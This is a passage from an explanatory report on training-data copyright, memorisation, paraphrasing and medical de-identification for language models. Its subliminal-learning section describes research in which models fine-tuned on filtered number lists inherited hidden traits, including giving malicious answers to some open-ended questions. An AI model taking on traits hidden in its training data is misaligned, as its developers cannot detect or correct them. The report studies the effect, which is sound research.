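Some matches are text that the objecting site does not own. Medical Xpress, a news site that blocks crawlers, had republished a Stanford press release that also appeared elsewhere. A match with the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange was Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is in the public domain. Facts also remain available in other newspapers' own reports of the same event, which reduces the loss without creating a copyright problem.

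Whether a work stays in the data can depend on earlier deduplication, because FineWeb kept one page at random from each group of near-duplicates. If that was the magazine's page, the opt-out filter later removes it and the profile is gone from that snapshot, but if it was a blogger's copy, the profile stays. Filtering before deduplication would be more predictable, but would always leave the blogger's copy.

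A developer could also compare the remaining pages with the removed ones and delete any that match. That would delete the bloggers' pages, but also the Stanford press release and Poe. Fan and colleagues consider filtering by web address the most practical method available.

Respecting opt-outs reduced memorisation only slightly. The researchers gave their models the first 256 tokens of each of 12,800 *New York Times* articles. On average, the longest passage that a model's continuation shared with the real article was 8 per cent shorter when the training data excluded works whose owners had opted out.

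### The Goldfish loss

The Apertus corpus still contains protected text from owners who never objected, and copies of text from some who did. To make the models less likely to reproduce this text, the team trained them with the Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*.

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For ordinary language models, it is the logarithm of the perplexity, an average over every token in the text. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of that average:

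Goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log p(token i, given all earlier tokens).

Here Gᵢ is 0 for the tokens left out and 1 for all others, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. The model reads every token but is not trained to predict the ones left out. Suppose the training program leaves out "honey" in "yesterday the beekeeper sold her last honey to a baker". The model learns to continue "her last honey" with "to", but not to continue "her last" with "honey". When it later generates the sentence, it may put another word there, such as "jar", and the rest of the sentence may then change too.

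Hans and colleagues use a hash function to choose which tokens to leave out, because choosing at random each time wouldn't work for repeated text. If the program left out a random quarter of the tokens and the corpus contained ten copies of a passage, the chance of leaving out a given token in all ten would be about one in a million. The hash function turns the h tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1, and the program leaves out the token at that position if the number is below 1/k. The same h tokens always give the same number, so the program leaves out the same tokens in every copy of a passage, except possibly near its start, where the preceding tokens may differ.

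A few uncertain tokens make a long passage much harder to reproduce. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and reproduces 256 tokens without error 77 per cent of the time. If it has to guess every third token, with a 0.95 probability of being right, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. For a 16-token passage, however, the rate falls only from 98 to 75 per cent.

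Apertus uses a k of 50, so the Goldfish loss leaves out 2 per cent of tokens, or about ten in a 500-token passage on average. A passage of 15 tokens, roughly eleven words, has a 74 per cent chance of having none left out. The loss therefore does little to stop a model memorising a telephone number or text as short as the eleven-word extracts in *Infopaq*, though researchers have also tried it on medical records.

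Hans and colleagues point out that with an h of 7, a model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" ends in "Power". Hashing a longer stretch of tokens makes such gaps rarer, but it also makes a small edit more likely to change the hash. Hans and colleagues used an h of 13 tokens, and Apertus uses 50.

To test the method under extreme conditions, Hans and colleagues trained an existing model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none with the Goldfish loss and a k of 4. Membership inference still worked almost as well as with the ordinary loss, so an author could gather evidence that a developer had used a text.

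*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) reports that a smaller k, which leaves out more tokens, reduced memorisation further but made the model worse at predicting text. Hans and colleagues could make up the difference by training for longer. Apertus leaves out 2 per cent of tokens, and the harm to prediction seems negligible. In the team's trials, a model with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 12.44 on Wikipedia with the Goldfish loss and 13.15 without it.

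### Memorisation tests on Apertus

The team had planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training corpus, each between 1 and 128 times. After training, the team gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. They measured the overlap with Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that the output contains in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two unrelated English texts score well above zero because both contain many common words such as "the" and "and".

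For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues noticed that the model often got stuck in loops when it always chose the most likely token, which could have lowered the scores artificially. They repeated the test, this time drawing each token at random from the most likely ones. The loops largely disappeared, and the scores were 0.175 and 0.180.

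These results are impressive, but the Goldfish loss may not fully explain them. The planted passages made up a tiny part of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and the *Hubble* experiments found less memorisation in larger corpora. The last planted passages also came 3 trillion tokens before the end of pretraining, which gave the models time to forget them. There is no Apertus model trained with the ordinary loss for comparison.

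*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the Goldfish loss with the ordinary loss in smaller experiments. A model with 8 billion parameters trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. This is strong evidence that the Goldfish loss reduces memorisation, though some may remain even at scores below 0.4.

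A few failures don't show in the averages for Apertus. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous texts that also appear widely on the web: poems by Keats, plays by Shakespeare, the US Constitution and the Bible. The planted versions had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, while web versions often break lines elsewhere. Software may also split the same words into different tokens.

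Differences like these defeat the method when h is 50. Any 50 tokens of a planted passage include at least two line breaks, so nearly every position has a different hash in a web version with line breaks elsewhere. The program then hides different tokens in each version, and the model can learn the tokens hidden in one version from the other. With an h of 13, the hashed tokens would often fit between two line breaks. Hans and colleagues also recommend standardising the text before hashing it, which could remove many such differences.

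Some other high scores were harmless because the passages were tables, recipe lists or contents pages, where a model can score well by learning the usual layout. But the 22 famous passages point to a legal risk. The songs in the Munich case, unlike Keats's poems, are still in copyright, and their lyrics probably vary from site to site in the same way. Opt-outs would not solve this either, unless every site with the lyrics had blocked AI crawlers. Xu and colleagues kept the same settings for Apertus 1.5 and extended the method to image and sound tokens.

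### Using only openly licensed text

A stricter developer could require permission for every text instead of looking for objections. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

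The corpus has 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, program code, Wikipedia, old books, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Ordinary web pages were the hardest to include. Software searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, but a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so the team checked the thousand largest sites by hand.

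A licence notice can also be false, because people sometimes repost a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and left out several well-known collections because of it. They also left out text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because its legal status is unsettled. The Apertus team was less cautious and used open models to write image captions for version 1.5.

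To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. They report that the models are competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. This shows that a developer can train a reasonably capable model on openly licensed text. But both Llama models date from 2023. Even the first Apertus models were trained on more than seven times as many tokens as the larger Comma model, so the supply of open text may become the main constraint.

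KL3M, another corpus for training language models, has stricter rules and therefore less variety. Its creators reject share-alike licences, which rules out Wikipedia and leaves about 3 terabytes of text, almost all of it government documents. Kandpal and colleagues compared models trained on KL3M and the Common Pile under the same conditions and found that the Common Pile models were substantially better.

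The novels in the Common Pile are mostly from before 1929, because later ones are generally still in copyright in the United States. It contains some openly licensed news but hardly any journalism from large newspapers, and little from magazines or personal blogs. The text is also mostly English. A model trained on it should learn a lot about patents and programming, but it would have few examples of how people write fiction or reviews today. KL3M lacks nearly all of these kinds of writing, and most informal writing as well.

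Requiring an open licence can keep some text that respecting opt-outs removes. Stack Exchange blocks AI crawlers, so the Apertus filter removes its pages, but its users' contributions carry an open licence and the Common Pile includes them. The same may apply to some of the medical text that Fan and colleagues found useful. One of the medical sites in their experiment belongs to BioMed Central, an open-access publisher whose articles generally allow reuse, and the Common Pile contains openly licensed medical papers from a public archive. Combining the two approaches might recover some of the lost medical knowledge with permission.

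### Larger models and more opt-outs

The main objection to the small compliance gap is that it was measured in small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can't store many rare facts, so removing them from the corpus has little effect on its performance. Fan and colleagues wrote a thousand multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. Their model scored 28.9 per cent with the newspaper's articles in the corpus and 27.5 per cent with opt-outs respected. Guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8 per cent without being given the articles. The gap could be much wider in a model that can learn most of the answers.

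Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that their models were too weak to test reasoning in mathematics and science, where a gap may also exist. They also did not test creative writing, and a corpus of educational pages would be poorly suited to detecting a loss there.

The baseline also understates the full effect of opt-outs. Common Crawl had already skipped pages that blocked its crawler when it visited, so those pages are missing from both versions of the corpus. The experiment measures only the effect of respecting later objections.

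Opt-outs are likely to matter more as more sites object. Many large sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. By April 2024, opt-outs covered between 5 and 7 per cent of the tokens in three major web corpora, and in January 2025 they covered 8 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu. Because the corpora differ, these figures don't show exactly how fast opt-outs are spreading. Fan and colleagues suspect that many small publishers currently make up for the large ones that have left. If the small publishers and the bloggers who copy articles also opt out, knowledge could disappear much faster than the token count falls.

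The later Apertus models show that developers can respect opt-outs at a much larger scale. After fine-tuning, the first 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, scored 87.5. The two differ in far more than their treatment of opt-outs, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the missing text. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 improved on nearly every test while still respecting opt-outs, so the first models had not reached the best performance possible with such data.

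A direct answer would require two large models trained on the same web crawls, one with opted-out material removed and one with it included. Meanwhile, a developer could limit the most likely losses by buying licences. In the experiment with medical text, adding about 10 billion tokens near the end of training, less than a thousandth of the size of the Apertus corpus, was enough to raise the scores.

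## Replacing copyrighted works with paraphrases

Copyright owners don't always agree to license their work. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a search engine for lawyers, wanted to train it on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), so Ross bought training material from a contractor whose writers had reworked Westlaw's text. Thomson Reuters sued, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

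### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The contractors had reworked headnotes, which are short summaries of single points of law that Westlaw's editors place above a court's opinion. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, they wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. They labelled each passage as a great, good, topical or irrelevant answer. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw linked to the headnote.

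The rewording could be very light. In an example from the 2025 opinion of the trial court in Delaware, a federal district court, a headnote defines originality in copyright as independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity. The contractor wrote a question asking whether originality means this, in almost the same words.

The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching questions and court opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal Ross no longer disputed that the contractors had copied headnotes. The Third Circuit therefore decided whether the headnotes were protected and whether Ross's use of them was fair, but not how thorough a rewrite must be to escape copyright.

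The court rejected Ross's argument that headnotes, which are largely paraphrases of public text, were too close to the opinions to deserve protection. It reasoned that editors choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to word them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. But in the Third Circuit, a summary of a public document can currently have its own copyright, so a developer can't assume that the summary is free to use.

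Rewording didn't help with fair use either, because the court was mainly concerned with what Ross was building. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross pointed out that its users never saw a headnote, but the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The judges' questions at the June hearing had already suggested that they doubted whether a system with the same function as the original could qualify as fair use, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court also saw a fast-developing market for licensing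 headnotes as training data, which counted against Ross even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to others.

The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. A chatbot developer can therefore argue that its use is more transformative, as two California judges accepted in 2025. The court's reasoning about licensing markets is harder to limit to search engines. Madigan, writing for a group that represents rightholders, expects that reasoning to matter for chatbots (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Copyright lawyers expect an early test in pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

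*Ross* is a weak precedent against paraphrasing itself. If the contractors had written their questions from the court opinions, or had changed the headnotes beyond recognition, Thomson Reuters would have found it much harder to prove that the memos copied anything.

### Facts and expression

Copyright protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that anyone may copy the names and numbers in a telephone directory, however much work went into collecting them. International copyright treaties make a similar distinction between ideas and expression.

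Suppose a magazine's profile of a beekeeper says, "By March, eleven of her fourteen hives had gone as quiet as a shut piano." A developer could replace this with "The beekeeper lost 11 of her 14 hives over the winter." The paraphrase keeps the number of hives, a fact that anyone may repeat, and drops the author's piano simile. A model trained on the paraphrase could answer questions about the hives but couldn't reproduce the original sentence. This is the main argument for paraphrasing, and it is a good one for sentences like this.

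But somebody has to copy the profile first to feed it to the rewriting model. In Europe, the text and data mining exception might cover that copy if the magazine hasn't opted out, but it is uncertain whether producing a replacement text counts as analysis that generates information. American courts have sometimes allowed a company to copy a rival's software to study functions that copyright doesn't protect. Ross relied on those cases, but the trial court rejected the comparison, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). A developer who discards the protected wording before training has a somewhat better case for the comparison than Ross did, but would still have to explain why it couldn't get the same facts elsewhere.

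A rewrite can also infringe the right to adapt a work. American law reserves translations, abridgements and other adaptations for the copyright owner. German law requires the author's consent to publish or exploit an adaptation, unless the adaptation keeps sufficient distance from the original. A paraphrase that follows the profile sentence by sentence, with the same anecdotes in the same order, resembles a translation, while a bare list of facts about the beekeeper does not.

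The argument for paraphrasing is weakest for fiction. In 1998 an American appeals court ruled that a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright. The publisher had argued that its questions only tested facts about the show, but the court held that the show's writers had invented those facts, so they were protected expression. Developers often turn web pages into questions and answers, and doing the same to a recent novel would raise this problem even if none of its sentences survived. Plots and characters can also be protected if they are detailed enough.

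Paraphrasing is more useful against claims about the weights and outputs, because a model can't memorise wording that isn't in its training data. The protection depends on how much the wording changes. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases still added to memorisation of the original when they kept most of its words. A developer could reject any rewrite that shares a run of eleven words with its source, the length of the extracts in *Infopaq*. This would catch many careless paraphrases, but it wouldn't detect a rewrite that copies the plot in new words.

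### Rephrased web pages in pretraining

Developers already train on large amounts of rephrased text, but usually to get more good training data rather than to avoid copyright claims. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from C4 in several styles, such as encyclopedia entries or questions and answers. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites.

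Mixing rewrites with real text made training about three times as fast. With the same amount of computation, perplexity on a varied collection of test texts fell by more than 10 per cent on average. Models trained only on rewrites did worse at predicting many kinds of real text, probably because the rewrites contained few of the typing errors, odd symbols and scraps of code that are common on the web.

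Nvidia used the method on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC, a corpus it released in December 2024. About 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. A model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned high-quality ones into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. Nvidia then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from this corpus. This model scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. Nvidia had also improved the way it selected pages, so rephrasing doesn't explain the whole difference.

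DatologyAI, which sells this kind of data preparation, reported further gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Models trained on its rephrased data scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher across 14 tests than models trained on the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. Training to the same performance was up to 7.7 times as fast with the rephrased data as with ordinary web data. The company also found that rewriting models with more than about 8 billion parameters brought little extra benefit, so using a smaller one can keep costs down.

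In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to find out which mixtures of training data work. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone.

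These results are more encouraging for adding paraphrases to a corpus than for replacing it with them, because none of the four projects removed a particular set of protected works and put only paraphrases in their place. A sensible plan would be to keep ordinary text from sources that allow training and paraphrase only the works that cause legal trouble. The openly licensed Common Pile could supply some of the ordinary text, although it has few recent novels or magazine articles. It is unknown whether a model trained this way would write good fiction, and the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning wouldn't measure this.

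### Several wordings of one fact

A model may learn no more from a single paraphrase than from the original, but it usually learns a fact better from several different ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in the *Physics of Language Models* series, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The models answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6 per cent when trained on five that differed in wording and sentence order.

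The models had learned the text of the single biographies almost perfectly but had trouble using what they had learned. If a town is always mentioned after the same three sentences, a model can learn to produce the town after those sentences without connecting it to the person's name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the most reliable remaining clue to the town.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI saw a smaller effect in more realistic conditions when it developed Kimi K2, a large model released in July 2025. It trained an early version on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

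| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original, ten passes | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing, ten passes | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings, one pass each | 28.94% |

Most of the gain came with the first rephrasing, which suggests that a clearer text helped as well as a more varied one.

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang and colleagues went beyond paraphrase. They had a language model write about how the people, places and ideas in 265 books and articles were connected, which turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on this text, a model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 56 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the works without access to them, up from 39 per cent. Plain paraphrases helped much less. Many of the works were stories, and a developer who did this with recent fiction would teach the model the kind of invented facts that the *Seinfeld*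 ruling protects.

Some of the benefit of paraphrases may come from not showing a model the same text repeatedly. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies. The model answered 6.8 per cent of questions about the companies correctly before this training, and 13.6 per cent after ordinary training on the original descriptions. Adding paraphrases that expanded the training data ninefold raised this to about 22 per cent. But the researchers reached nearly 27 per cent with the originals alone by hiding a different random set of tokens in the model's input on each pass. Elsewhere they report 27.4 per cent for tenfold paraphrasing, an oddly large jump from the ninefold result, so the exact size of the benefit from paraphrases is unclear.

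Hiding tokens takes much less compute than paraphrasing, and combining the two worked best. But hiding tokens doesn't solve the copyright problem, because the model still had to predict every word of the original, including the hidden ones, and so learned the author's wording.

### What a paraphrase loses

A model trained on paraphrases of a novelist's books doesn't learn how she writes. It may learn from reviews that her sentences are long and dry, but that isn't enough to imitate them well. This would be an advantage for some developers, since authors often object to imitation. Others want a model that can discuss a writer's style, which it can't do well without examples.

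A model trained on paraphrases also can't quote the originals exactly. A user who asks for the opening line of the beekeeper's profile will get either a refusal or an invented line. In legal texts, losing the exact wording can change the meaning, because a contract that says a supplier "may" deliver early is different from one that says it "shall". A developer could keep short quotations and mark them, which would preserve some exact wording but bring back a little of the protected text.

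A rewriting model can easily drop rare details without anyone noticing. It may turn "eleven of her fourteen hives" into "most of her hives", which is true but less informative. Maini and colleagues rewrote no more than 300 tokens at a time because longer passages tended to lose information. Shorter passages keep more details, but their paraphrases are more likely to follow the original closely, which a developer worried about adaptation wants to avoid. A list of facts could keep the numbers without following the prose, though it would lose the author's reasoning.

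Paraphrasing is not meant to protect privacy, and rewriting private records safely requires other methods.

### What the rewriting model adds

The rewriting model can introduce errors. If the profile says that mites killed the bees, but the model was trained on many articles about pesticides killing bees, it may write "pesticides" instead. Ten rewrites of the page may then all repeat the error, and a model trained on them has no original to correct it. Moonshot AI compared each rewrite with its source to catch such changes. Automatic checks like this are likely to miss small changes, such as a wrong date.

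The paraphrasing model may also reproduce protected wording it has memorised, such as a line from a famous song that the source only summarised. The model may itself have been trained on unlicensed text, which is why Kandpal and colleagues kept the output of such models out of the Common Pile.

A corpus that one model has rewritten tends to sound like that model. Using several formats helps but doesn't restore the variety of thousands of authors. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models get worse when each generation learns from text generated by the previous one, and that unusual material disappears first. Keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Paraphrases should be safer than free generation because each one starts from a human text, but a developer who keeps rewriting the same corpus with newer models would lose some of that safety.

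### Subliminal learning

A rewriting model might also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated such an effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and a few permitted separators, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists. The second copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

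The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure program code, which earlier work had found makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The model then generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the filtered lists gave malicious answers to about 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the comparison models. Traits also passed through program code and written solutions to mathematics problems.

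The effect generally did not occur when the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them had different starting weights, as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 do. It also did not occur when the researchers put the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on one model's output can't move the other away from the first, whatever the output is about. The proof covers only one small step, so it explains why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be after long training.

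Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning depends on a small number of tokens where models with different traits would have chosen differently. The effect is fragile, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Paraphrased corpora therefore probably carry this risk only in particular set-ups. A company meets the main condition if it has its own chatbot rewrite a set of manuals and then fine-tunes the same underlying model on the result, but normally not if it pretrains a new model from random weights on another company's rewrites. Cloud and colleagues studied numbers, code and mathematics, not paraphrased articles, in which the rewriting model has less freedom because it has to keep the source's meaning. Using a rewriting model from a different family is an easy precaution, but it doesn't stop the ordinary transfer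 of visible traits. If the rewriting model softens every criticism in the news, any model trained on the rewrites can learn to do the same.

### Data laundering

Critics of paraphrasing call it data laundering when a developer uses it to hide where the data came from. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who rewrites protected texts, trains only on the rewrites and later claims never to have used the originals. The term fits a developer who paraphrases pirated books, but it is unfair to one who has lawful access, respects opt-outs and keeps records of what it rewrote, even if the two developers' training data look the same.

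Rewriting a text before training makes its use much harder to detect from outside. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles and another on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. They then used the original articles to run five membership inference tests, which estimate whether a model was trained on a given text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tests scored between 0.97 and 1 for the first model and between 0.52 and 0.60 for the second. An author could usually expect lower scores than the first model's even without rewriting, because membership inference works far less well on texts that appear only once among trillions of training tokens.

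The researchers address this by guessing how the developer rewrote the texts. A second language model rewrites some of the owner's texts in different styles, such as news, instructions or song lyrics. The auditor checks which style the suspect model continues most confidently, then uses the suspect model's responses to refine the rewriting instructions. With the refined instructions, the auditor rewrites all of the owner's texts, along with similar texts that the suspect model can't have seen, and runs the usual tests on both sets. If the model consistently predicts the owner's rewritten texts better than the others, it has probably learned from rewrites of the owner's texts.

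This restored a detectable difference for three model families. The auditor needs only the suspect model's responses and token probabilities, not its weights, but many companies don't reveal token probabilities to their users. Li and colleagues also simulated the laundering themselves. A developer who mixed many styles, or reduced each article to a list of facts, would presumably be harder to catch.

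A positive result would show that a developer had probably used the works, but not that the use was unlawful. It could still help an author persuade a court to order the developer to hand over its training data. In *Ross*, the strongest evidence was the contractors' memos, which the judge could compare directly with the headnotes.

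## Removing personal details from medical notes and other records

A hospital that wants to train a model on its patients' notes needs to keep most of the facts in them without letting anyone identify a patient. Paraphrasing the notes isn't enough, because it keeps the identifying facts too. The usual solution is de-identification, which means removing or replacing details that point to a person.

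### The American rule

The American health privacy rule, known as HIPAA after the 1996 act behind it, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It doesn't cover de-identified data, and a hospital can de-identify its data in two ways.

One way to de-identify medical records, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and photographs of the face. The hospital must remove locations more specific than a state, except for the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It can keep only the year from dates such as birth or admission, and ages above 89 become "90 or older". The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must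 also not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

The alternative is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data and documents why there is a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient, even by combining the data with other available information. The rule sets no numerical limit for this risk.

Safe Harbor is predictable and takes little work to apply, because software can search for most of the identifiers on its list. But the list suits database columns better than a doctor's prose. It doesn't include a patient's job unless the job is unique. Official guidance gives the example of a patient described in their record as the current president of a state university. Software that looks for names and numbers could easily miss that description.

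### The European test

The GDPR has no list of details to remove. Data are anonymous for a holder who has no means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, taking into account cost, time and technology.

An organisation that shares records still has duties to the people in them even if the recipient can't identify anyone, as *EDPS v SRB* shows. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that the agency had to tell the people who wrote them about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty is judged from the agency's position when it collected the comments. A hospital that sends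 coded notes to an AI company would probably have the same duty towards its patients.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, apply the ruling to a hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. If the hospital instead hired a company to train a model on its behalf, the hospital's ability to identify the patients would count for both, so the records would remain personal data for the company. Publication is riskier still, and in an earlier case about a press release, the court took into account that investigative journalists would read it.

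The draft also sets three criteria, which the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) summarizes in plain words. No combination of attributes may be unique to one person, no record may be linkable to other data about the same person, and no one may be able to deduce specific and meaningful information about individuals. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

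The law has not changed yet. The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, but the data protection authorities objected that it went well beyond the court's rulings, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. The member states' governments kept the old definition in their September draft and stated separately that pseudonymised data aren't personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The position they agreed on in October also keeps the definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, and they will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

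De-identification can be worthwhile even if the result is still personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, list pseudonymising scraped text among the ways a developer can limit its use of personal data.

### One note, three treatments

Suppose the beekeeper from the magazine profile goes to hospital, and a doctor writes: "Marta Keller, 43, a beekeeper from Ashby, came in on 14 March 2024. She had fainted on 12 March after a sting, and her sister Ines gave her adrenaline. She has slept badly since losing eleven of her fourteen hives over the winter."

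The hospital's software finds the patient's name, the village and the dates, but misses "Ines". The table shows the first two sentences after each treatment. The third sentence is the same in every version.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 43, a beekeeper from, came in on. She had fainted on after a sting, and her sister Ines gave her adrenaline. |
| Placeholders | NAME-1, 43, a beekeeper from PLACE-1, came in on DATE-1. She had fainted on DATE-2 after a sting, and her sister Ines gave her adrenaline. |
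| Surrogates | Julia Moreno, 43, a beekeeper from Langton, came in on 2 May 2024. She had fainted on 30 April after a sting, and her sister Ines gave her adrenaline. |

Deleting personal details leaves broken sentences, and a model trained on many of them may learn to write that way. Placeholders keep the sentences grammatical and show what kind of detail is missing. Numbered placeholders also let a reader tell whether two mentions refer to the same person.

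The numbering should start again with each document. Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024) did this with business calls in *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, because a code that follows a person from one text to the next lets a reader collect everything about that person. The health data company IQVIA gave each patient a fixed code in records from 800 Italian family doctors, covering about a million people. It called the data anonymous, but regulators said the code made re-identification possible, according to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026).

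When software deletes personal details or replaces them with placeholders, any details it misses are easy to spot. A reader who sees "Ines" in a note full of placeholders knows that the name is real. In an invented call that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, the software replaces a speaker's first name but leaves her surname, "green", beside the placeholder because the transcript has it in lower case. It also recognises only the end of an email address that a customer spells out.

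Surrogates, which are realistic substitutes, hide such mistakes. A reader of the third version has no reason to think that "Ines" is any more real than "Julia Moreno". Suppose a collection of notes contains 1,000 names and the software finds 950 of them. If it deletes those names or replaces them with placeholders, the 50 names left are all real. If it replaces them with surrogates, the reader sees 1,000 names, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being real, as long as the real ones don't stand out.

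However, real names can still stand out. If the software had replaced "Marta Keller" in the first sentence but missed "Mrs Keller" in a later one, the mismatch would give the surname away. Attackers can also search for missed details systematically, as Carrell and colleagues showed in 2019 with 800 outpatient notes containing surrogates. Acting as attackers, they marked everything that looked like an identifier in half the notes and used these to train their own detector. They then ran it on the other half, expecting it to miss the same sorts of details as the hospital's detector had, and treated the identifiers it missed as real. They correctly picked out 211 of the 310 real identifiers that had slipped through, but also wrongly picked 191 surrogates. The surrogates therefore gave partial protection, keeping about a third of the leaks hidden.

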